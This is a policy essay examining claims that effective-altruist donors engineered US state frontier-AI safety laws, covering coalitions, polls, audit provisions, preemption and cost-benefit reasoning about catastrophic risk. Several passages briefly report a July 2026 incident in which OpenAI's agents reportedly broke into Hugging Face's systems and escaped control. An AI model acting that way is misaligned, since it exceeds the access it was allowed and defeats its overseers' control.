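At least five of the 54 on the list have documented funding from donors tied to effective altruism, and the true number is almost certainly higher. Encode names two such funders on its website. Open Philanthropy's database shows grants to the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. If all 17 AI safety groups had such funding, and Anthropic were counted because Bankman-Fried was an early investor, the total would be 18, a third of the list.

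Some of the remaining 36 could have received money too, since the Future of Life Institute also funds groups outside AI safety, such as the Center for Humane Technology. But effective altruists are very unlikely to control the state's main union federation or the University of California. The network supplied two of the bill's three sponsors and perhaps a third of its supporters.

The bill's other supporters may have backed it for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The bill reserved three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute consortium for labour organisations and protected employees who reported dangers, so unions had reasons to support it. The University of California was the preferred home for the computing cluster. No provision dealt specifically with children, but the children's groups may have wanted a precedent for holding technology companies to account, or to help an ally.

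Sponsors also recruit supporters, often by asking them to sign a joint letter. The Senate's analysis quotes a letter from Secure AI Project that a coalition of technology equity groups had joined. A signature shows that an organisation was willing to back the bill, but doesn't show that it put much effort into doing so. The Senate's list of supporters, which differs somewhat from the Assembly's, includes the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network. Encode's founder had described the Omidyar Network in 2023 as her group's main funder. Counting a donor and the group it funds as two supporters makes a coalition look a little broader than it is.

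The nine opponents were all business associations. Five opposed the bill outright: the Business Software Alliance, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The other four opposed it unless legislators amended it further: CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. No consumer, civil liberties or taxpayer group registered opposition.

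### What independent polls found

Polls are more direct evidence about the public than coalitions, which consist of organised groups. The table gives one finding from each of five national polls in 2026, none of which came from an AI safety group or a technology company. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) gives the Fox News result, and *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News, 2026) describes the sample. The Associated Press reported the Quinnipiac result, and *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (EMARKETER, 2026) describes the method. The other results come from Napolitan News Service (2026), YouGov (2026) and The Center Square.

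| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The pace of AI use | 60 percent "too quickly", about a third "about the right pace" |
| Napolitan News Service, 9–10 March | 1,000 registered voters | Whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America | 39 percent good, 39 percent bad |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Whether government does enough to regulate AI | About three-quarters said not enough |
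| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Feelings about advances in AI, with any number of answers allowed | 54 percent cautious, 47 percent concerned |
| The Center Square, 1–4 June | 2,585 registered voters | The amount of government regulation | 45 percent "too little", 23 percent about right, 13 percent "too much" |

Public support for more AI regulation dates back to at least 2024 and spans both parties. Bevan cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 58 percent thought AI regulation did not go far enough and 21 percent thought it went too far. In the Quinnipiac poll, about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found that majorities across party lines thought government had not done enough, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly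 concerned about AI*. These results are hard to reconcile with The Dossier's theory that only a disguised left-wing campaign could interest Republicans in AI regulation.

The polls are weaker evidence of support for frontier AI bills. None of the questions in the table mentions safety frameworks, incident reports or catastrophic risk. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes, job losses or a nearby data centre. People can also want more regulation without trusting the government to write it. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Those respondents might favour state laws more as a result, or they might be sceptical of government in general.

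A better poll would explain what a bill requires and give the best arguments on both sides before asking for an opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) specialises in surveys that brief people first. Its AI questionnaire began its section on current problems by telling respondents that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to, given wrong information or treated some groups unfairly. That is more informative than a bare question, but even a careful briefing can influence the answer, because people who have just read a list of failures may be more willing to support regulation.

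### How the wording changes the answer

Two of the polls, taken about a week apart, show how much a question's format affects the answers. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI, and about eight in ten were "concerned" or "very concerned". YouGov asked people to select all the feelings that applied from a list, and 47 percent ticked "Concerned". Public opinion can't have changed that much in a week. People answering on a scale have to say how worried they are, even if they seldom think about the subject, while people given a list can choose "curious" or "cautious" instead. An advocate could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the second.

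The questions about regulation differ too. About three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents said that government did not do enough, but only 45 percent of The Center Square's said "too little". The Center Square surveyed registered voters, not all adults, more than two months later. It also offered the answer "about the right amount", which 23 percent chose. Another 19 percent gave none of the three answers. Even in this less favourable poll, more than three times as many people wanted more regulation as wanted less.

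The gap can be much larger when campaigners write the questions. In the summer of 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times on SB 1047 and found between 59 and 70 percent in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. The institute stressed safety tests and companies' responsibility for catastrophic harm in its questions. The chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive jobs out of California.

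Both sides chose the features that helped them, but the chamber's question was more misleading because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which very few small start-ups could afford. Together, the results suggest that most Californians had no settled opinion of SB 1047 and were reacting to the description they were given.

The poll that Encode and Secure AI Project commissioned in Utah deserves the same caution. It found about 90 percent support for HB 286, roughly what one would expect from a question about whether AI companies should have plans to protect children and the public, since few people would say no unless the question also mentioned a drawback. The independent polls make it plausible that most Utahns would have backed the bill, but not that nine in ten had considered the bill and wanted it.

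### Broad support, low priority

People can favour a law without caring much whether it passes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supports stronger AI safety rules, reproduced figures that the Democratic pollster David Shor published in October 2026. AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk of falling behind China.

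This combination helps to explain how the state bills passed. Legislators are unlikely to anger many voters by supporting an AI safety bill, or to lose an election by opposing one. When voters aren't paying close attention, organised groups have more say over which bills legislators take up and what goes into them. Critics are therefore right that the public did not demand SB 53 in particular. The same lack of attention helps industry lobbyists, who got the audits removed from SB 53 even though most people wanted more regulation.

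AI may not remain a low priority for voters. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz linked the attention to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got into outside systems, and to Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. A rise that follows such news can fade, so the ranking needs to be repeated in a quieter month.

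### Did the network create the fear?

Critics reply that if effective altruist donors paid for years of frightening messages, these polls may only measure the campaign's success. Roytburg reported that Sacks blamed "propaganda money". Changes in American opinion over time are a better test of this claim than Sacks's comparison with China.

If the money had created the fear, attitudes should have worsened as the donors spent more. Napolitan News Service has asked the same question about programs like ChatGPT three times:

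| Date | Good for America | Bad for America |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35 percent | 34 percent |
| July 2025 | 48 percent | 28 percent |
| March 2026 | 39 percent | 39 percent |

The first poll came weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and about three months after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Opinion then improved for two years, even though donors kept funding the movement heavily. It fell back to an even split within the next eight months. A steady campaign of persuasion would not normally produce that pattern, but three polls are too few to rule out a delayed effect or a more successful campaign in late 2025. The poll question was also about existing chatbots, which people may like while fearing future AI.

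Polls show public concern about jobs and data centres, which are not what the effective altruist donors mainly talk about. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area. These concerns may have other sources, since AI companies' own executives have also predicted large job losses and people can see data centres going up near their homes.

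Matthew Adelstein made much the same point against Sacks in 2025, but Shor's figures make it less convincing now. In Shor's polling, 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Someone can think it likely that AI "could" be a threat without expecting a catastrophe, but a large part of the public now accepts at least a mild version of the movement's central warning. That counts against the claim that the public doesn't share the movement's concerns, though a successful persuasion campaign would also produce this result.

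The timing of the latest rise in attention suggests that events had a large effect. OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves disclosed the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped, and effective altruist donors did not cause it. Critics can fairly reply that sympathisers, including Encode's general counsel, helped to publicise Coxon's resignation, and the network probably did help the news to spread. But whoever repeats it, a warning about AI getting out of control is more persuasive just after that has happened.

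Data on who saw the groups' messages would be more informative than another national poll. Researchers could show the groups' advertisements to a random half of a sample and interview everyone again some months later to see whether any effect lasted. They could also compare places where the groups campaigned heavily, such as Utah during the fight over HB 286 or Manhattan during the Bores race, with similar places where they did not campaign. Both comparisons would need polls from before the campaigns began, because people who already fear AI are more likely to notice warnings about it.

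The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 adults in February and March, asked a similar number the same core questions in June and July, and broke down the answers by party, age and use of AI. Later rounds would be much more useful for testing Sacks's theory if they also asked where people had heard of AI's dangers. Encode, Secure AI Project and Leading the Future could all afford such a study, and each would have reason to publish results that supported its position.

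## Are states used as testing grounds for national rules?

Claim 3 is that a lobby is using a few states to write AI rules for everyone. This could be true even if most Americans want stricter rules for AI companies. Critics such as Sriram Krishnan treat this tactic as underhand, but Americans have praised the states as places to try out new laws for almost a century.

### The ice company and the laboratory

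The idea of states as testing grounds comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, which Louisiana State University reproduces as *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*. Oklahoma required a licence to sell ice. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued to stop Liebmann from selling ice without one. The Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that a state can't justify infringing someone's liberty by calling the law an experiment. Brandeis replied that a state may, "if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

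Brandeis noted that Arkansas had since passed a similar law and that legislators in five other states had introduced bills to regulate ice-making. Similar bills in several states at once therefore fit his idea of states as laboratories. But his defence assumes that a state's own people want the experiment and that they alone bear its consequences. It applies less well to a law if an outside group chose the state for its influence on Congress, or if the law mostly affects people who live elsewhere.

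A state law also works as an experiment only if someone examines the results. When Illinois legislators passed their frontier AI bill in May 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for five months and New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect. Nobody could yet know whether publishing safety frameworks prevents accidents, so Illinois could learn from California only that a legislature would pass such a bill and a governor would sign it.

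### What the advocates say

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours in late May 2026 that once one governor has won credit for signing an AI law and one legislature has withstood the lobbying, other states feel safer following. She said California's law had made Encode's work easier in New York and Illinois. She also said the state laws gave opponents of preemption leverage in Congress, because those opponents could refuse any federal law that offered less than the states already had.

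Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project said much the same to Transformer that week. He called the Illinois bill "the next step in AI safety" and said advocates would not accept a weak deal on preemption, because stronger state laws gave them "a stronger hand to play".

These remarks confirm much of claim 3. Two of the groups most active on state frontier bills say openly that they value the bills partly for their effect on national law. But Revanur said the real gain from the California and New York laws was that both states were building the capacity to regulate AI and could act quickly if Washington did not. Encode is also trying to make sure that the offices enforcing the laws have enough money and expert staff, which it would have little reason to do if the laws were only leverage for national rules.

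In a 2025 essay, nomadsvagabonds told longtermist funders that they didn't need a law in every state, because a win in a market as influential as California's sets the national default. The essay recommended concentrating on California, New York, Illinois and Ohio, where the industry's money was going, and moving staff between states as needed. Three of those four states now have frontier laws, but the California and New York bills were already well advanced when the essay appeared, so the laws are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem.

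Secure AI Project and Encode then spent much of early 2026 working in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, which are too small to set a national default. A frontier AI law in a Republican state would probably do more to win over Republicans in Congress than to change how companies behave. Model Republic, a newsletter that defended Utah's HB 286, stressed that the bill prepared the way for a federal framework. The choice of states therefore fits Wisor's talk of bargaining better than the essay's advice.

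Revanur and Wisor say they want a federal law stricter than any state's, which is close to the opposite of the regulatory patchwork that the Dossier calls the network's "explicit goal." They do benefit from the threat of a patchwork, because a company that fears fifty sets of rules has more reason to accept a strict federal law.

Sympathisers further from these groups don't seem to know of any master plan. In November, Felix Moses (2026) posted his notes, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. He had been surprised by an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time workers dealt with AI safety legislation in California. He hoped somebody was drafting a law to set safety standards that a model must meet before release, but he didn't know who. Moses is new to the subject, so his ignorance doesn't prove much. He chose California because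 he thought dangerous AI might arrive very soon and wanted whatever rules could take effect within a year.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts his main hope in Congress. After the midterms, he urged California to take big steps immediately, but only as a "stopgap measure" until federal legislators could act.

### Plans from before 2025

At least two people close to the movement had the idea for this strategy before Congress tried to block state laws, so it does not look like self-defence. In 2022 a research fellow on an existential-risk programme at the University of Chicago wrote a 50-page study of how California could regulate AI so that companies would follow its rules everywhere. The fellow argued that effective altruists undervalued state government, and that California offered something like federal influence with fewer resources.

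However, the study is a poor match for the legislation that followed. It put the chance that companies would apply a California rule nationwide at about 80 percent for rules on training data or rules sorted by risk, as in the European Union, but at about 20 percent for rules based on the amount of computing used in training. SB 1047 and the frontier laws that came after it all use a computing threshold.

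Nathan Calvin made a similar case in 2024, while working on SB 1047. He thought California's power over AI companies came more from the size of its market than from their offices there, and that states offered more openings to change policy than Washington did.

People with no interest in effective altruism could reach the same conclusion. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that policies like Wiener's could bring many of the benefits of national legislation and might be easier to pass in California because Democrats dominated its government.

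Most of the early effort went into Washington. Open Philanthropy was already funding fellows in Congress when Wiener published his first outline in September 2023, and the licensing proposals that circulated that year were for federal legislators. The states look more like a second route, which a few people recommended early and many more took once Congress stalled. Krishnan accused the groups of wanting to "sneak in" national laws, but they have discussed this route on podcasts and public forums for years.

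### The path of the audit requirement

Statements of strategy are easy to make, and people who have just won tend to describe their success as planned, so the history of a single provision is better evidence. Safety groups have wanted outside audits of AI developers since at least 2024, and the requirement has been added and dropped several times.

| Date | Measure | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
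| August 2024 | California SB 1047, vetoed a month later | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
| July 2025 | California SB 53, in committee | Compulsory from 2030 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53, as passed | None |
| May 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft | Compulsory, by federally licensed organisations |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Compulsory, by federally licensed organisations |
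| September 2026 | California SB 813 | Voluntary, by state-approved organisations |

If the victim of an AI accident sues a developer, SB 813 lets the developer cite an audit in its defence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, but neither law requires developers to hire one.

The strict rule came first, in SB 1047, and Revanur says Encode had to give up the audits in negotiations to get SB 53. A plan to tighten rules from state to state would have started with a weak one. Other states did not wait for California, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in November 2025 that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with audits. The pattern looks like that of a lobby that asks for the same thing in every state and accepts whatever it can get.

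The same paper is still good evidence that the groups mean to go further. It argued that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law, because a company could comply by announcing that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The group wanted Congress to add verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and a way to update the rules.

Illinois may well have influenced Congress. In late May, Transformer reported that Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws, and predicted that safety groups would now accept nothing less than audits. The draft he published with Trahan days later included audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft already incorporated the Illinois law, although Pritzker had not yet signed it. The draft also used the states' revenue threshold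 and much the same definition of catastrophic risk.

State rules became the model for a federal bill within nine months of SB 53's signing, much as the advocates had hoped. But the legislators who copied the rules also wanted to stop states from adding to them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum.

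The timing doesn't prove that Illinois was responsible for the audits. A 269-page draft takes more than a week to write, and OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach by the middle of May. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that third-party auditing was one of the few ideas that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported. Congress could have taken up auditing for that reason alone.

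The federal draft's wording suggests another source, SB 813, which California legislators had been considering since 2025. Both use the term "independent verification organizations" for auditors. According to Capitol Releases, Fathom, a nonprofit that Moses lists as active on AI policy in California, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market of such verifiers. The shared term is thin evidence, but it hints that the federal design drew as much on SB 813 as on the Illinois law that Encode and Secure AI Project had backed.

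Legislators also have their own reasons to copy each other. In early 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described state officials working together across state lines on technology policy. One such network is a task force of younger legislators led by Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. They told Pluribus News that it would promote "practical standards". Dean Ball, who has opposed many of these bills, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that most of the lawmakers behind them simply felt an urge to do something about AI.

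The accidents of July 2026 came too late to explain the audits. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates Hugging Face's first disclosure of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents to 16 July, six weeks after the federal draft appeared. Events explain the history of shutdown requirements much better. SB 1047 had a shutdown requirement, which SB 53 left out. Then on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They had probably been working on the bill for more than two days, but the incident gave them a reason to publish it. In September the sponsors of another bill, on controlling AI agents, cited the Hugging Face incident (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

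Newsom also changed his mind after events in the news. On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory audits and kill switches. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill containing both. Encode had been lobbying him throughout, so the lobbying alone can't explain the timing.

### The industry's version

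OpenAI has the most explicit public plan for setting national policy through the states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (May 2026) that the company wanted several big states to pass matching laws to "de facto create a national standard". He modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one.

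Lehane, who lobbies for OpenAI, said the company had been particularly successful with the governors of California and New York, who worried about losing their share of the AI economy. He claimed some of the credit for the match between the two states' laws. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions. But Calvin, one of Lehane's main opponents, agreed that OpenAI had weakened New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to bring it into line with California's.

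Calvin was less sure there had been a plan. He told Politico that OpenAI's work in the states had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" until Illinois. Lehane may have presented a series of improvised fights as a plan after they were over, and Revanur and Wisor may have done the same.

The company and the safety groups disagree about where the process should stop. Lehane (2026) wrote in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the essential elements of a common standard are published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond them. Wisor's phrase "next step" implies that more steps will follow.

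Conservative groups use the states in the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes seven model AI policies from the council (ALEC), a nonprofit that has drafted bills for state legislators since 1973. One of them, the Right to Compute Act, would require government agencies to show a compelling interest before imposing new restrictions on AI tools or other computing. ALEC also complains that inconsistent state rules could hamper interstate commerce. That worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with objecting when outside groups supply the same bill to many states, as ALEC itself does.

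Technology companies also spend money on state politics. Politico reported that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature by May. Claim 3 therefore describes ordinary American lobbying rather than something peculiar to effective altruists, though that doesn't make the safety groups' strategy admirable.

### Rules that cross state lines

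An AI company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state's rules can bind the company nationwide. The state's experiment then carries the risk to the rest of the country that Brandeis promised it would not, and a Texan who dislikes California's rules has no vote there. This objection applies to OpenAI's strategy as much as to Encode's.

Andreessen Horowitz has made this into a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) starts from Congress's power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this power that a state may not burden that trade excessively, even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from 1970, a court weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits and strikes the law down if the burden is "clearly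 excessive". Some courts also reject laws that control business done wholly outside the state, as a federal appeals court did in 2025 with a Minnesota law on insulin prices.

The most relevant precedent is a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. The Court observed that producers could change all their farms, set some aside for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack these options because a company can't write a safety plan that covers only its New York business, and someone who publishes an open model can't stop New Yorkers from downloading it. Many AI tools are also free, so the developer has no price to raise.

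They describe the technology correctly, but they wrote in September 2025 about proposals harsher than the frontier AI laws now in place. Their main examples were two measures on discrimination and the first version of the RAISE Act, which could have blocked a model's release. They also emphasize the cost to start-ups, but the final laws exempt most start-ups.

The pork case gives some idea of how large a burden would have to be to invalidate a state law. Four justices would have struck down California's ban, partly because it raised prices by an estimated 9.2 percent, but they were in the minority. A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to spend $46 million a year on compliance to bear a comparable cost. A published safety framework and an audit should each cost far less than that. Perault and Ramaswamy have a better point about benefits, since nobody has shown that this kind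 of paperwork makes AI safer, and it will take some years of incident reports and audits to find out.

The complaint about the Texan's vote doesn't depend on winning in court. Ball and Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024) that states may regulate many things about AI, but that rules for the models themselves should be federal. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress can override those laws at any time with an ordinary statute, and that the Senate almost unanimously declined to do so in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* adds that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with differing state rules.

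Congress's inaction is weaker evidence of consent than this reply suggests. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told a House committee that federal silence on a national issue is not an invitation for states to act on it. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so it can fail even if most members of Congress would accept it. The groups that point to Congress's power to override state laws have also worked hard to stop it from using that power. Revanur credits the defeat of preemption partly to a coalition that Encode helps hold together through monthly calls for hundreds of allies.

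Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that opponents of regulation share the blame, because they had spent a year keeping the federal government from regulating AI and so had left states free to pass stronger laws. A federal law would not necessarily end the argument. Under the "floor preemption" that Trahan proposed in November, California could still add rules that companies follow everywhere, though Texans' own representatives in Congress would have had a vote on whether to allow that.

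## Is the agenda ideological or in the public interest?

Whether California or the federal government should make the rules for AI is a separate question from whether the rules are good. Critics often answer the second question by pointing to where the rules came from, and claim 4 is mainly an argument of this kind. Grant databases, roll calls and bill texts can't show whether an agenda is ideological, partly because people use "ideological" to mean several different things.

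### What the two terms mean

A policy can be ideological in at least three senses:

- It comes from a comprehensive moral outlook, a set of beliefs about what matters in life as a whole, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism.
- Its supporters stick to it whatever the evidence.
- They impose it on a public that doesn't want it.

The polls mostly count against the charge that the agenda is being imposed on the public, since many more Americans want stricter AI rules than looser ones. The other two charges, that the agenda comes from a philosophy and that its supporters ignore evidence, need separate tests because either can be true without the other. For example, someone can oppose the death penalty on religious grounds and still follow the research on deterrence closely.

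Comprehensive moral and religious outlooks are common in American politics. The Nebraska Catholic Conference spoke in favor of that state's frontier AI bill, and nobody called it a Catholic bill. The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens may hold such outlooks, but should be able to defend laws on the most basic questions with reasons that people with other outlooks could accept. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies a similar principle to AI. On this view, it matters little whether a bill's backers are longtermists, as long as they can make the case for it to people who aren't.

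A law can be in the public interest in two senses. It can prevent more harm than it causes, or it can come out of a fair and open process in which the people affected can find out who wants it and argue against it. A law can do either without the other. For example, a bill that lobbyists wrote in secret might save lives.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, argued that safety rules are good for people. Sacks had warned that an AI regulator would resemble the state offices that license drivers, with companies queuing for approval while China pushed ahead. Kahn replied that food safety rules probably favour restaurant chains, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation must destroy competition. The state frontier laws also don't make companies queue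 for approval. But the benefits of AI safety laws are harder to measure than those of food safety rules, because nobody can count the catastrophes a law prevented the way health inspectors count cases of food poisoning.

### The argument from longtermism

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Longtermism gives enormous weight to tiny risks of extinction.
2. The bills rest on that reasoning.
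3. The bills are therefore ideological.

Arguing against SB 1047 in 2024, Reason magazine wrote that longtermists treat any extinction event, however unlikely, as an infinite loss. Two newsletter writers, Malone and Malone, have since compared this reasoning to Dick Cheney's "One Percent Doctrine", which held that the government should treat a one percent chance of a terrorist catastrophe as a certainty. They argue that once the feared outcome is bad enough, its low probability no longer limits what those in power will do.

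The premise about longtermism is largely right. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the "astronomical scale" of the far future, and that the view, if correct, would call for major reallocations of resources. The comparison with Cheney is less accurate, because someone who multiplies harms by their probabilities gives a one percent chance of a harm a hundredth of the weight of a certain one. The two would weigh the same only if the harm were infinite, since a hundredth of infinity is still infinite.

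People who aren't longtermists sometimes take that step too. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues against genetically modified crops by treating irreversible global ruin as an effectively infinite harm, so that no finite benefit could outweigh even a small chance of it.

Some evidence supports the premise about the bills. Tarsney and Thomas list Nick Beckstead, now the chief executive of Secure AI Project, among longtermism's proponents. A post on Open Philanthropy's website listed US policies that its writer guessed "would reduce existential risk from AI in expectation", while warning that the list shouldn't convince anyone. So at least some people in and around the movement choose policies by asking what would prevent extinction. This helps explain why they support a bill, but to show that the bill itself rests on longtermism,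 a critic would have to show that it makes little sense without longtermism.

### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to justify such spending with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Agencies put a price on reducing the risk of death by finding out what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average.

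Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year federal programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |
| Assumed cut in the chance of a global catastrophe that decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
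| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans already alive | About $517 billion |

The programme would therefore be worth its cost even if future generations counted for nothing. Shulman and Thornley used the Transportation Department's lowest figure for the value of a life and a high discount rate, both of which make the programme look worse. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

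Shulman and Thornley have ties to effective altruism. The 2024 version of their chapter lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a member of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Yet they agree with the critics that longtermism is a poor basis for government policy. They write that a policy built on it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, such as higher taxes and cuts to Social Security, and that voters would never accept it. They want longtermists to stick to cost-benefit analysis in politics and not lobby privately for more, though critics can't check whether anyone follows this advice.

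The chapter also suggests that a longtermist law could be recognised by its spending on things that do little for the present generation, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild civilisation. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such measures. Their safety plans and incident reports, if they work at all, protect people alive now.

Shulman and Thornley's method gives a rough idea of what a state law would have to achieve to justify its cost, although they did not study state bills and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of their programme. Suppose a frontier AI law costs ten large developers $20 million a year each, or $2 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the benefit to Americans already alive would cover that cost if the law cut the decade's chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 260,000.

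Preventing smaller disasters could also justify the law, without considering extinction or future generations. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts just above 50 deaths. At the Transportation Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, 50 deaths amount to $590 million, so a law costing $200 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such disaster about every three years.

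The critics' second premise is therefore too strong. Some of the bills' backers reason as longtermists, but the bills don't depend on that reasoning.

### The objection that the probabilities are guesswork

Critics can reply that one in 260,000 is also a tiny probability of an enormous harm, so the ordinary calculation has the same weakness as the longtermist one. The most important number in Shulman and Thornley's example, the cut of 0.1 percentage points, is also their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over a century. They call the AI estimates the most speculative.

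Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should not be based on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts. For human extinction by AI, there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so estimates rest only on personal judgement. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record on other questions) put it at 0.38 percent.

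Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Detecting her mistake with one standard scoring method would take about a hundred million forecasts.

The range of estimates matters less for a cheap law than it seems. The table below shows what share of the AI risk the $2 billion law would have to remove to cover its cost, assuming the same risk in every decade and Shulman and Thornley's value for a life.

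| Estimate of the risk | Share of it the law must remove |
|---|---|
| Ord, 10 percent in a century | 1 part in 2,700 |
| Median AI expert, 3 percent by 2100 | 1 part in 1,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38 percent by 2100 | 1 part in 125 |

Even on the superforecasters' estimate, removing less than 1 percent of the risk would be enough to justify the law. But nobody has shown that publishing safety plans removes any of it. A law could also increase the risk, such as by diverting safety researchers to paperwork or moving development to less careful companies, and the same calculation would then be a reason to oppose it.

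The result also depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop particle colliders, examines the judge Richard Posner's calculation of whether one collider was worth a minute chance of destroying the world. He valued each life at $50,000, which is 1/140 of Shulman and Thornley's lowest figure. At that value, the $2 billion law would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about one in 1,800 to justify its cost, which is roughly the entire AI risk that the median superforecaster estimated for a decade. Cost-benefit analysis therefore shows that a non-longtermist can reasonably support a frontier law, but not that everyone should.

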